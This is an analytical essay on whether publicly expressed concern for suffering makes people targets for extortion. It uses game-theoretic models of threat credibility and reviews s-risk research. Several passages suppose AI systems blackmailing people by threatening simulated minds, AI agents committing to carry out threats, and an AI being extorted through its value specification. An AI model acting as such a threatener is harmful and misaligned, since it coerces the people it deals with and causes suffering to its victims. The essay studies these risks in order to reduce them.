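# Does Public Concern About Suffering Invite Extortion?

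## What is the worry, and what does it assume?

Some people believe that preventing suffering matters more than almost any other aim, and they say so openly in essays and charity mission statements. The worry is that others can learn from this what to threaten. A powerful enough future agent, whether human or artificial, could threaten to cause suffering on an enormous scale.

Suppose a man writes to an animal charity that he has bought a thousand hens and will let them starve unless it sends him $5,000. He has nothing against hens and gains nothing from starving them. A garden furniture company would throw the same letter away, but it is harder for the charity's staff to dismiss because they care what happens to the hens. A similar threat against strangers in a distant country would also put pressure only on people who care about them.

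More familiar kinds of extortion threaten something the target owns. In the opening example of *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice has a button that would destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. Nearly anyone in Bob's place would mind losing the money, whereas the man with the hens has to find someone who cares what happens to them. He is attempting moral coercion, which means pressuring someone to act by endangering others whom that person feels bound to protect.

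### Suffering-focused ethics and s-risks

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give foremost priority to reducing suffering, though they differ on how strong that priority is. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes views that give suffering more weight, so that an act that adds to it is justified only if it also brings about a much greater amount of good. Other views, including negative utilitarianism, give intense suffering lexical priority, meaning that an act that avoids a net increase in such suffering is better than one that does not, whatever else is at stake.

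The difference matters for extortion because someone who holds the weighted view will pay only up to some limit to prevent a given harm. Someone who takes the lexical view literally, and considers only the single threat, will pay any amount unless the money would have prevented more suffering elsewhere. Ordinary people care about suffering too. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that nearly all plausible value systems would favor avoiding suffering on a vast scale. Suffering-focused people differ from others in how much else they would give up to prevent it.

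An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has occurred on Earth. Suffering could reach that scale because future populations could be enormous. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity might eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds lived in hellish conditions, their suffering would far exceed all the suffering in history. Baumann (2018) points out in *A typology of s-risks* that an s-risk has to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude. Factory farming therefore does not qualify, although the meat industry was killing some 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, according to DiGiovanni's figures.

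Baumann sorts s-risks by how they come about. Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way of reaching some goal happens to involve suffering, and whoever pursues the goal either does not care or will not accept a less efficient alternative. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example, and future versions might involve huge numbers of simulated minds, run for research or entertainment. Agential s-risks come from agents who cause harm deliberately, for instance out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent, as when wild animals suffer on many planets. If humans had carried the animals there, Baumann would class the risk as incidental.

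Threats that someone carries out belong with the agential s-risks, though the fit is a little awkward. Baumann describes agential harm as harm that an agent actively wants to cause, and the man with the hens wants $5,000 rather than dead hens. Baumann nonetheless includes threats that one side in an escalating war makes to force the other to yield. DiGiovanni's definition is broader and includes any s-risk that an intelligent being causes on purpose. One example is a conflict between AI systems that fail to compromise and do terrible things as a tactic. None of them values the harm for its own sake, so this kind of s-risk could arise even in a world without sadists.

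### Threats, extortion and credibility

A threat is a declared intention to do harm unless someone meets a demand. Extortion is using a threat to get something, where the threatener would not otherwise want to do the harm. The target is the party whose choice the threatener hopes to change. The victim may be a third party, as the hens are.

Whether a threat works depends heavily on its credibility, meaning how likely the target thinks it is that the threatener will carry it out after a refusal. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses a short game to show why credibility is hard to achieve. The threatener makes a threat, the target gives in or refuses, and after a refusal the threatener decides whether to carry it out. The game can be solved by reasoning backwards from the last step. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice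 $500 and cannot change his answer, so if she cares only about her money, she won't press it. Bob expects this, so he refuses. Alice expects his refusal, so she has no reason to threaten him. Game theorists call the result a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that every player's plan remains the best available at each later point in the game.

This reasoning can fail for real threats in several ways. A threatener who expects to make more threats later can carry out this one to build a reputation. People also punish others at their own expense without any such plan. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Players typically reject splits they find unfair, and Clifton notes that rejecting a split is equivalent to carrying out the threat in the one-shot game. Finally, a threatener can use commitment, binding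 herself in advance to a course of action. If Alice can convince Bob that she has made it impossible, or very harmful to herself, not to press the button, then refusing no longer makes him safe.

### Extortion, trade and retaliation

Bob would rather lose $1,000 than $10,000, and Alice would rather gain $1,000 than spend $500. If he pays, both end up better off than if she presses the button. A bargain between two merchants also leaves both better off, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that the two situations are equivalent on payoffs alone. Telling them apart requires a default option, meaning what the threatener would have done if there were no demand to make.

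Trade leaves both parties better off than that default. In extortion, one party threatens the other with an outcome worse than the default unless the other hands something over. Carrying out the threat usually hurts the threatener too, or at least brings no benefit. Retaliation also harms both sides, but it responds to an uncooperative or harmful act by the other party. Alice's demand is extortion because she would ordinarily have left Bob's money alone.

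People disagree about defaults and have reasons to misstate them. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes a negotiator who warns that his president is crazy. He is trying to move the default in his own favour by claiming that he isn't threatening anyone and only needs help to hold back what his side would otherwise do. The article also gives the example of one person with food and another with water, who will both die if they fail to trade. It is not obvious that "both die" can serve as the default when neither would ever let it happen.

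Philosophers of coercion have met the same problem in choosing a baseline. Most accounts since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay compare a proposal with a baseline, which *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* describes as the situation before the proposal was made. Suppose a passer-by proposes to pull a drowning man out of a river for a fee. This is an offer compared with what would have happened had nobody come along, but it looks more like a threat compared with what the passer-by owed him. Wertheimer, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* summarise, accepts that several baselines are useful and that the choice among them depends on the question at issue.

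Laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency technically extort help from a pure egoist, who would otherwise walk past. Yet most people benefit from such laws and regard them as legitimate. *Factors of extortion scenarios* concludes that the moral line between extortion and acceptable threats is largely practical: people condemn extortion because its existence harms most of them, and tolerate proportionate retaliation because the prospect of it keeps others cooperative.

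Telling trade from extortion is a practical problem for people who care about suffering. Suppose a farmer keeps hens in bad conditions and offers to close the farm if a charity pays him. If he would have kept the hens anyway, this is trade, and the charity might do well to accept. If he opened the farm because he expected charities to pay for closures, it is extortion, and the two farms may look identical from the outside. The *Notes to Coercion* even report a theory on which you coerce a neighbour who disapproves of your watching television if you ask him for money to stop. One rough test is to ask what a payment encourages. Paying an extortioner gives others a reason to try the same thing, whereas a successful bargain makes further mutually useful deals more likely. The test helps only if the charity can find out why the farmer keeps hens.

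A threatener with a grievance, real or invented, can do as much damage as one who wants money. *Factors of extortion scenarios* focuses on extortion for simplicity but treats retaliatory threats as comparably worrying.

### The argument in six premises

Put as an argument, the worry needs all of the following.

1. Some agent can cause a great deal of suffering at little cost to itself. This is false if suffering on a large scale is expensive to produce, or if prosecution, retaliation and lost trade make it expensive. Where the proposed victims are digital minds, the premise also requires that such minds can suffer, which DiGiovanni notes is philosophically controversial.
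2. Another agent cares about that suffering and holds something worth taking, such as money, political influence or computing power. This is false if those who care hold nothing a threatener wants. Some resources make poor loot: *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that a potential target might accumulate knowledge that is useless to a threatener rather than money.
3. The first agent knows this about the second. This is false if the target's values stay hidden, or if she can misrepresent them and the threatener has no way of checking.
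4. The first agent can make the threat credible. This is false if the threatener would plainly have no reason to go through with it after a refusal and cannot commit to doing so. Threats that only the distant future could fulfil are especially hard to back up, since the conflict will be long over by then.
5. The target is likely enough to give in that threatening pays. How likely is enough depends on what the threatener stands to win and lose. The premise is false if potential targets refuse as a rule and threateners expect them to. It can also fail where a target could pretend to comply while quietly sabotaging what the threatener wanted.
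6. Public speech about suffering raises one of these quantities: how many people care, how sure a threatener can be that they do, or how likely they seem to give in. This is false if threateners would find out anyway, or if what people say in public lowers the quantities as much as it raises them. A person who announces that she will never give in, for example, has made giving in more costly to herself.

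All six come in degrees, so a weak premise shrinks the worry without necessarily abolishing it. The first five lead to the conclusion that someone will have a reason to make threats, which is still a step away from suffering. If the target pays at once and the threatener keeps his word, the hens live. The suffering comes when a target refuses and the threatener goes ahead, or when a threatener carries out part of the threat early to prove that he means it. (Payment has its own price, since it invites the next threat.)

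### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that threats could cause great suffering does not assume that anyone holds suffering-focused views. A government with ordinary concern for its citizens would be horrified if a rival threatened to torture them, and the warring AI systems DiGiovanni describes could cause immense harm even if no one had heard of negative utilitarianism. Histories of war and coercion are relevant to this claim.

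An extortioner has reason to pick whoever looks most vulnerable, so people who care about suffering are attractive targets only if they look more vulnerable than others. A charity with a small budget may look less promising than a rich company that badly wants its files back. Sotala and Gloor raise the possibility that civilisations would deliberately create intense suffering to extort agents who want less of it. If they are right, concern for suffering can attract threats, but in their scenario it would do so whether or not anyone had announced it.

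The claim that publicly expressing concern about suffering makes extortion more likely compares speech with silence, so it needs evidence that speaking adds to the danger. Suppose that kidnappers seize a journalist and her government pays a ransom. The payment is evidence that threats against a life can put pressure on those who value it, but not that talking about the value of life led to the kidnapping, since the kidnappers would have known without being told that governments want their citizens back alive. Equally, evidence that speech adds little to the danger would not show that the danger is small. If a powerful threatener could work out people's values without reading anything they had published, those who had kept quiet about their concern would be no safer than those who had spoken.

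## When does caring about something make threats against it pay?

Before the man with the hens posts his letter, he has to work out whether the charity would rather pay than risk the hens, and whether the attempt is worth his trouble. A small model covers both questions. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them, and they are round to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

### The target's choice

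Call the threatened harm H and give it a size of 1,000 units. A unit might be one day of severe suffering for one animal. The target puts a weight w on the harm, meaning how much she would give up to prevent each unit for certain, so at w = 0.5 she would pay up to 500 to prevent all of it. If she refuses, she expects the threatener to carry out the threat with probability q, which is just its credibility written as a number. Refusing costs her q·w·H on average, and giving in costs her the demand, D. She gives in when

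q·w·H > D

Suppose the demand is 100 and the target puts q at 0.5. If her w is 0.05, her expected loss from refusing is 0.5 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 25, so she refuses. If her w is 0.5, the expected loss is 250, so she pays, and the threatener could have demanded up to 250.

The less concerned target is still in danger, because she would have paid a demand of 20. Weak concern lowers the amount a threatener can demand, but it protects her completely only when that amount falls below what the threat costs him to make. With the costs used below, this happens at a w of 0.01.

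D also has to include everything the target loses by giving in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that meeting a $10,000 demand may cost much more than $10,000 if it encourages others to make threats. If the target with w = 0.5 expects her payment to bring two more demands of 100, giving in costs her 300 in total, and she should refuse.

### The threatener's choice

The threatener pays k to make the threat, whatever happens next. That might cover the price of the hens and the risk of arrest. Carrying out the threat costs him a further c. If p is the chance that the target gives in, he gains on average when

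p·D − (1 − p)·q·c − k > 0

With D = 100, q = 0.5, c = 20 and k = 5, the threat is profitable on average when p exceeds 15/110, or about 0.14. The threatener can therefore profit even if six in seven targets refuse.

Victims can suffer a great deal even when the threatener earns little and has nothing against them. At p = 0.2, he makes an average profit of 7 per threat. Four in five targets refuse, and he carries out half of those threats, so two threats in five end with the full 1,000 units of harm. That is an average of 400 units of suffering per threat.

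If the threatener knew exactly how much the target cared and how far she believed him, p would be either 0 or 1. *Research priorities for preventing threats* explains that a threatener who can predict her accurately makes the threat only when he foresees that she will give in, so he never has to carry it out. Values of p between 0 and 1 come from his ignorance. Suppose one in five of the people he might write to has w = 0.5 and the rest have w = 0.05. Writing to people at random earns him 7 per letter on average. If only one in ten has w = 0.5, he loses an average of 4 per letter.

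If he can tell the two groups apart, he writes only to the concerned people and makes 95 from each, or nearly 245 if he raises his demand to just under 250. Knowing what people care about is therefore worth a lot to him. (Whether he would learn it from public statements is a separate question, taken up later.) The effect on the victims is less clear, because better information means that fewer of his threats are refused but also makes threats worthwhile in populations where writing at random would lose money.

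Political scientists have met the same problem in nuclear crises, where neither government knows how much the other will risk. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* treats this incomplete information as essential to a crisis and models it explicitly in a bargaining game, which earlier game-theoretic work had generally not done. Comparing the game with richer but less fully specified accounts of such crises revealed several inconsistencies.

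### How threateners make themselves believed

Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off, so he needs some way of keeping q above zero. Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg worked on this problem in the 1950s, largely independently of each other. Schelling was an economist, and Ellsberg lectured on blackmail and worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation.

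In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argues that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of his freedom. Suppose a buyer would pay $20,000 for a house if he had to. He makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price, plus the lost $5,000, would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet can only take $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling also points out that the seller can try to get around this by offering the third party a modest sum to call off the bet.

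A threatener can use the same device. Schelling observes that the threatener has no incentive to carry out the threat, before or after the refusal, but does have an incentive to bind himself to it, because the threat gets him the money. In the model, starving the hens costs the man 20. If he has staked 30 on going through with it, relenting costs him more. Schelling adds that the more certain the punishment is to follow a refusal, the less likely it is to happen, since the target gives in. This holds only if she can give in and knows about the commitment. If she has already bound herself to refuse, or his letter gets lost, the man starves a thousand hens and gets no money.

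Looking unreasonable can make a threat as credible as being bound to carry it out. In one of Schelling's examples, a man knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. This resembles the worry about suffering, because the householder is under pressure only if he cares what happens to a stranger.

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the printed version of a lecture he gave in March 1959, sets out a game in which the victim of blackmail can resist or comply and the blackmailer can punish or let the matter go. Ellsberg lists four ways of making a threat plausible:

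1. The blackmailer can bind himself irrevocably.
2. He can put up a forfeit, as the house buyer does.
3. He can leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for him to do.
4. He can appear irrational, or actually be irrational, for which Ellsberg's example is Hitler.

Ellsberg also worked out how plausible a threat has to be. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* gives an example in which the damage to the target is 0 if she resists and the threatener backs down, 20 if she complies, and 100 if she resists and he punishes her. Complying does a fifth as much damage as being punished, so she should comply if she thinks the chance of punishment is above one in five. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk, which is D/(w·H) in the notation used here. For the target with w = 0.5, it is 100/500, or one in five. For the target with w = 0.05, it is 2. Since no probability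 exceeds 1, she would not pay 100 even if the threatener convinced her that he would punish her.

A target's response to a threat depends on what she believes. Ellsberg's main example was a New York bank robbery in December 1958. An elderly woman passed a teller a note saying that her glass held acid and that she would throw it in his face, and he gave her $3,420. When the police caught her at a second robbery, the glass held tap water. Tim Harford reasons in InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013) that a quick-thinking teller might have refused, since throwing acid would only have earned her a longer sentence.

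A bluffer never incurs c, so in the model her threat is worth making once p exceeds 0.05. Bluffs don't harm the victims, so a world full of them would be much less worrying than one full of sincere threats, but the target can't tell which kind she has received. Harford also notes that the teller had little to lose by complying, because the money wasn't his. The demand was large only for the bank. A charity's staff are also spending other people's money, though most of them presumably care a good deal about what it could do elsewhere.

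Some threats are too terrible for anyone to promise to carry out. During the Cold War, NATO could not defend West Berlin with ordinary forces, and answering a Soviet move there with nuclear weapons might have meant national suicide. Arms Control Wonk (2017) traces Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance" to this situation. The threatener gives up part of his control over what happens after a refusal, so he only has to convince others that disaster might happen, not that he would choose it. This is one reason to treat q as a probability instead of classing threats as credible or not.

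A threatener can also divide the threat into pieces. Schelling suggests that a series of small threats is easier to believe than one large one, because the threatener has an obvious reason to carry out the first few as a lesson. He can also start with something mild that grows worse with time, such as cutting off a food supply. Threats to cause suffering are easy to divide in these ways. The man can begin with ten hens, or put all one thousand on half rations, and write again next week. A kidnapper with one hostage can't divide a threat to kill her, although he can threaten to hurt her by degrees, which is also a threat to cause suffering.

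Finally, the target has to believe that the threatener will stop if she pays. Schelling works through a game in which one player gets her way only by making a threat and a promise together. If the target thinks the hens will starve with probability s even after she pays, paying lowers the probability only from q to s, so she gives in when (q − s)·w·H > D. At w = 0.5, she refuses to pay 100 once s is above 0.3. Seeming mad can therefore work against the threatener, because a man who seems mad enough to starve hens out of spite may also seem unlikely to feed them once he is paid.

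### Baumann's three conditions

Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* proposes three ratios as rough tests of whether extortion will work, using the example of Alice, Bob and the button.

- r₁ is what the threatener can gain divided by what he can lose, and it should be above 1. Alice can gain $1,000 or lose $500, so r₁ is 2. If the button destroyed $5,000 of her own money, r₁ would be 0.2 and the threat far less plausible.
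- r₂ is the cost of giving in divided by the further loss the target suffers if she refuses and the threatener goes ahead. It should be below 1. Bob loses $1,000 by paying and another $9,000 if Alice presses the button, so r₂ is about 0.11. A demand for $10 would bring it down to 0.001. A demand for $9,000 would raise it to 9, and Bob would have little reason to pay.
- t is the harm to the target divided by the cost to the threatener, and it should be above 1. Here it is $10,000 divided by $500, or 20. If the button also destroyed all of Alice's own $10,000, t would be 1.

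Baumann expects extortion to work well only when all three are favourable, and offers the thresholds as heuristics without a proof. Two of them can be put in terms of probability. When r₂ is below 1, the critical risk is below one half, so a target who thinks the threatener is as likely as not to carry out the threat will give in. Bob's critical risk is only 0.1. When r₁ is above 1, a threatener who carries out the threat after every refusal can still profit even if targets refuse more often than they give in, ignoring the cost of making the threat. Neither threshold is a hard limit. If Bob were 95 per cent sure that Alice would press the button, she could get $9,000 out of him.

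The third condition is weaker. When the demand is for money and both sides value money equally, it follows from the other two. Bob would lose more than twice what Alice demands, and she demands more than pressing the button would cost her, so his loss must be more than twice hers. The case meant to show t failing, where Alice would destroy all her own money, also fails the first condition, since she would be risking $10,000 to gain $1,000. Schelling denies that a threat needs to hurt the target more than the threatener. The driver of a new car can get his way by threatening to crash into an old one, even though he would lose more, provided the other driver believes him.

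The ratio t can also be hard to measure, because it divides one person's loss by another's, while each of the first two ratios compares gains and losses for a single person. Dividing works for Alice and Bob because both losses are in dollars. It is much less clear how to divide a charity worker's concern for a thousand hens by the man's inconvenience in starving them, and nothing either of them does would show whether the answer was 25 or 5.

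In the model, the target's concern affects r₂, while r₁ is 5 whoever the target is. At w = 0.5, the threatened harm matters to her as much as losing 500, so r₂ is 100/400, or 0.25. At w = 0.05, the same harm matters only as much as losing 50, which is less than the demand, so she would rather see the threat carried out than give in. Caring more about something makes threats against it profitable because giving in then seems like a smaller loss by comparison.

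### How does suffering differ from other things people threaten?

Everything so far would apply equally to a threat against a painting. Concern for suffering might be easier to exploit because it can grow without limit as the harm grows, people who hold it may think no benefit makes up for the suffering, and the victims can be anywhere.

Bob has $10,000, so avoiding a threat against his money is worth at most $10,000 to him. Concern for one's family is far more intense, but it covers only a few people. In the model, concern for suffering has no ceiling, because w·H grows for as long as H does. Concern for life can grow in the same way, so someone who thinks a billion deaths are a billion times as bad as one is just as exposed to large threats. But the number of people alive limits a threat to kill, whereas suffering can continue for as long as someone keeps the victims alive.

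A limit on a target's concern makes a large difference to how much she would pay. Suppose a third target has w = 0.5, but her concern stops growing once the harm matters to her as much as losing 150. The table gives the most each target would pay when q = 0.5.

| Target | H = 1,000 | H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.05, no limit | 25 | 250 |
| w = 0.5, no limit | 250 | 2,500 |
| w = 0.5, limited to 150 | 75 | 75 |

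The mildly concerned target refuses a demand of 100 when the threat is small but gives in when the threat is ten times larger. The target whose concern has a limit refuses both times, although she cares more than the first about any modest amount of suffering. Concern that keeps growing with the number of victims can therefore leave someone more exposed to extortion than strong concern about small numbers does. The drawback of a limit is that once a person's concern stops growing, she has no reason to prefer 1,000 victims to 10,000, even when nobody is threatening her.

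Making a threat larger helps the threatener mainly when the target has a lot to give and their concern keeps growing with the threatened harm. Baumann suspects that a threatener would stop short of arbitrarily large threats because they cost more to carry out. Schelling says that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe, since a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. But the threatener in the model can't count on success, so the cost still matters. If ten times the harm costs ten times as much to inflict, c rises to 200. With the demand still at 100, the threatener needs p to be above about 0.53. If he can raise the demand to 1,000, he needs only about 0.10.

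The second feature is that no benefit counts as compensation for the harm. Money makes up for lost money, so an insured owner may hardly care whether someone burns down his warehouse. People accept small risks of death for better pay or a shorter journey, though few would sell their lives outright. Most parents would refuse any sum to let someone torture their child, and would give up everything they owned to prevent it. A person who gives suffering lexical priority has the same attitude toward intense suffering in general.

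In the model, this means a very large w. The critical risk for a demand of 100 is 0.2 when w is 0.5, 0.02 when w is 5, and 0.002 when w is 50. The threatener then hardly needs to be believed, which removes the obstacle that Schelling and Ellsberg thought most important.

However, someone who cares only about suffering will also value the money by how much suffering it could prevent. Suppose the threatener demands 100, which her charity could use to prevent 600 units of suffering. The threat carries a one-half chance of 1,000 units, or 500 on average, so she should refuse. How much she cares makes no difference, because w now multiplies both sides of the comparison. She pays only if the threatener can create suffering more cheaply than she can prevent it. A devoted but hard-headed activist may therefore be a worse target than a kind donor who would otherwise have spent the money on a holiday.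 But if the threatener can put 10,000 units at risk as easily as 1,000, the comparison is 5,000 against 600 and the activist pays.

The last factor is where the victims are. A kidnapper needs a particular child, whose parents can lock the door, and an owner can move his valuables, but nobody can guard every creature that might suffer. A threatener can therefore choose the victims that are easiest to reach and hurt, or buy his own, as the man with the hens did. This lowers both k and c. If making the threat costs 1 instead of 5 and carrying it out costs 2 instead of 20, the threat pays even if only one target in fifty gives in.

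Someone who cares about all human lives equally is exposed to extortion in this way too, but killing people is risky almost everywhere because the police will look for the killer. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that other powerful parties can retaliate against a threat to something they also value, while most people might be indifferent to a threat against something only a few care about. Farmed animals have fewer protectors than people do, and digital minds, if they can suffer, might have even fewer.

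With a threat of ordinary size, an extortioner would usually gain more by threatening a parent or a company than someone who cares about suffering in general. Parents care more about their own child than almost anyone cares about a thousand hens, and companies have more money. That could change if someone could easily inflict huge amounts of suffering and the people who cared about it had enough money or power to be worth threatening.

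## What have researchers on extreme suffering said about it?

If digital minds can suffer, an advanced AI system might create as many victims as its computers could hold just by running software, whereas the man with the hens had to buy his. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this possibility mind crime in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In one example, an AI studies human psychology by simulating people in enough detail to make them conscious, putting them in different situations, and then deleting them. Bostrom also wrote that an AI might threaten to mistreat simulated minds as a form of blackmail.

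Lukas Gloor wrote about mind crime in 2016, and Sotala and Gloor reprinted that material in their 2017 paper. After a passage on simulations run for research, they make the same suggestion in a single sentence, that an AI might use simulated minds for blackmail. They don't estimate how likely this is. The suggestion supports the claim that threats could cause great suffering. They also assume that the AI could find someone who cared about the simulated minds, but don't say who that would be.

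In the same paper, Sotala and Gloor connect extortion with concern for suffering when they reply to an optimistic argument by Carl Shulman. In 2012 Shulman imagined civilisations that spend part of their resources on computers designed to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible from each unit of energy. If a unit of energy can produce equal amounts of either, even a slight bias towards kindness would leave more pleasure than suffering overall. Sotala and Gloor reply that some civilisations might create suffering for extortion, as mentioned earlier, and could exploit the benevolence that makes Shulman hopeful. Here they do claim that those who care about suffering may be attractive targets, but they don't say how often such a threat would end in suffering rather than in the target giving in.

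### When the target is an AI system

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2017) considers an AI system that someone might extort. He uses "hyperexistential risk" to mean an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Suppose engineers give a system a complete description, V, of everything humans value. Because V ranks every possible outcome, it identifies the worst as well as the best.

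Yudkowsky sees two ways that representing V in an AI system could go wrong. A small error could reverse the system's goal, so that it pursued the worst outcome instead of the best. DiGiovanni describes a similar error on a smaller scale, when OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid text that people had rated poorly, but a bug made the model produce as much of it as possible. Someone could also extort the system, and the most effective threat would be to bring about the outcome that V ranks lowest. Unless the engineers have made the system immune to extortion, representing V could therefore make that outcome more likely.

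His preferred remedy is to avoid giving early systems a full description of human values, and above all to leave out the parts that identify fates worse than death. The engineers could instead build a system for limited tasks that avoids all side effects except those its operators have approved. If it learns from examples that people have labelled, they could give death and everything worse than death the same label. An extortioner would then gain nothing by threatening torture instead of death. This resembles the limit on a target's concern in the previous section and has a similar drawback, since a system that had to choose between the two would have no reason to prefer death. (He also considers giving the system something harmless to fear, which belongs with the defences discussed later.)

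Yudkowsky doesn't think these catastrophes are likely. He expects that most simple goals would lead a powerful AI merely to kill people, and that even a design close to a hyperexistential catastrophe would cause one only with further bad luck. He recommends precautions partly because so few designs carry this risk. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that could destroy it, but engineers may be able to stay well away from designs that could cause something worse.

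The danger comes from what the system values, whether or not those values are public, so the argument is not a warning against publishing a list of one's worst fears. If the engineers leave out the parts of V that describe fates worse than death, the system has no special concern for a threatener to exploit, whereas a person who stops writing about suffering still cares about it. V also contains the whole of human values, so the argument would apply equally to a system whose designers had never heard of suffering-focused ethics.

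### Threats against altruistic values

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks, made a stronger claim in the preface to Clifton's research agenda, which it began publishing as a series of posts in December 2019. The Center singled out strategic threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI agents or by people with AI assistance, which it said "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". It also counts s-risks from conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected.

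Expected suffering is the amount of suffering multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of a trillion units of suffering therefore counts the same as a certainty of a million units. The Center could be right even if probably nobody will ever carry out such a threat, provided that carrying it out would cause enough suffering.

The sentence also doesn't imply that threateners will target altruists more often than other people. Carrying out a threat against Bob's savings would destroy $10,000, while carrying out one against an altruist might mean torturing a great many minds, so threats against altruists could cause most of the suffering even if extortioners usually targeted other people. The sentence is mainly evidence that the Center believed threats could cause great suffering. It assumes that some threats would exploit altruistic concern, but doesn't address whether altruists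 make that concern more dangerous by talking about it.

The preface gives two reasons to worry about strategic threats: they have endangered civilisation before, most obviously during the Cold War, and advanced AI may greatly increase the harm they can do. The Cold War is good evidence that threats can be dangerous, but we can learn little from it about threats against altruists, because each side threatened the other's cities, which even a completely selfish government would have wanted to protect.

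A reviewer of the agenda reached a similar conclusion by elimination. An AI with no moral concern for people would have little reason to make them suffer when it could get rid of them, and there is little reason to expect an actively malicious one. That leaves conflict and carried-out threats as the most plausible routes to an s-risk. The reviewer thought that the agenda made sense for people who believe s-risks far outweigh other dangers, but that others should worry more about an AI that doesn't care about them.

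This may rule out the alternatives too quickly. Sotala and Gloor point out that pain evolved because it helps guide behaviour. Suffering could therefore arise without malice or a threat if an indifferent AI needed huge numbers of worker programs and using pain to guide them was the most efficient way to get the work done.

### Why would anyone carry out a threat?

The agenda treats extortion as one way powerful agents can fail to cooperate. Clifton observes that carrying out a threat is wasteful in much the same way as going to war, so the agenda draws on research into why rational governments fight when a settlement would leave both better off. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three explanations: the governments may be unable to trust each other to keep to a settlement, they may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to divide what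 they are fighting over.

Robert Powell showed in 2006 that countries need not go to war over stakes that are hard to divide. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. Each has an even chance of winning a war but would lose 20 by fighting, so war is worth 30 to each on average. If both trusted a computer simulation of the war and gave the territory to the simulated winner, each could expect 50. Clifton concludes that broken promises and private information are the more plausible causes of conflict.

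Both problems can also arise in extortion. The charity can't be sure that the man will feed the hens if it pays, and if he misjudges how much it cares, he may end up starving them. On this view, hiding how much one cares can be dangerous too. The private information in Clifton's discussion of war is about military strength and the costs and benefits of fighting, so applying the point to moral views takes a further step.

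Clifton also worries about commitment races, an idea from Daniel Kokotajlo. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so both have reason to do it as early as possible, but if both do it they crash. AI systems or the people in charge of them might similarly rush to commit themselves to carrying out threats.

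Being able to observe each other could make these races safer or more dangerous. A country that watches its rival closely will probably notice if the rival starts building a doomsday device. But a driver has more reason to throw out his steering wheel if others can see him do it. Clifton leaves open which effect is stronger. Both effects depend on whether others can see what a threatener has committed himself to, which is separate from whether they can see what a target cares about.

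The Center now dates the agenda to January 2020 and directs readers to a newer overview for its current priorities, so the sentence about altruistic values is best read as its view at that time. The Center was still interested in conflict in 2023, when DiGiovanni wrote on its website that one of its focus areas was technical work on reducing the risk of conflict between AI systems.

### What do the advocates say about advocacy?

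Several of these researchers have also considered whether to spread concern for suffering at all. Baumann has written about both threats and advocacy. In his posts on threats, from around 2017 and 2018, he mostly considers when a threat will succeed and how people might prevent it. The example of Alice's button involves only money, so the heuristics he draws from it apply to any target. His typology of s-risks supports the claim that threats could cause great suffering.

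In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Baumann lists values that might be worth spreading, including suffering-focused ethics, which he holds himself, and the idea that people should try to reduce s-risks. He thinks winning over a small minority could achieve a lot. For example, society cares fairly little about farmed animals, yet basic welfare laws and stunning before slaughter prevent a large part of the suffering that would otherwise occur.

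Baumann also argues that advocacy is robust, meaning that it is likely to do good however the future turns out. His reason is that people who come to share a value will tend to promote it unless they are extremely irrational. He adds in brackets that there are reasons why advocacy may be less robust than it seems, and invites interested readers to contact him about his unpolished material on the subject. He was writing about threats at around the same time, but the essay doesn't indicate whether extortion was one of these reasons.

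One objection Baumann does discuss is that spreading one set of values may provoke others to spread the opposite. He replies that altruistic values rarely have exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimise total welfare. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about a backlash, but it would not help against extortion, because the man with the hens wants $5,000 and doesn't need to disagree with the charity about anything. The argument for robustness has a similar gap, because it covers what new supporters would do but not what other people might do to them. Baumann is mildly optimistic about advocacy, though unsure whether it does more good than trying to shape new technology directly.

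DiGiovanni also sees promise in promoting suffering-focused views. An s-risk can occur only if those who hold most of the power in the long-term future are not motivated enough to prevent it, so spreading these views might reduce every kind of s-risk. That reasoning is strongest once people concerned about suffering hold most of the power. Before then, they might have enough power to be worth threatening but too little to stop the threatener.

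The guide also warns that advocacy could backfire. Campaigns for rival values might cancel each other out, and people trying to reduce as much suffering as possible might do harm because they understand the world poorly. Concern for new kinds of beings might lead future civilisations to create more of them, some with miserable lives. DiGiovanni cites Brian Tomasik and Magnus Vinding on this danger. Concern for more kinds of beings would also mean more victims if an error made an AI increase the suffering of those it was supposed to care about.

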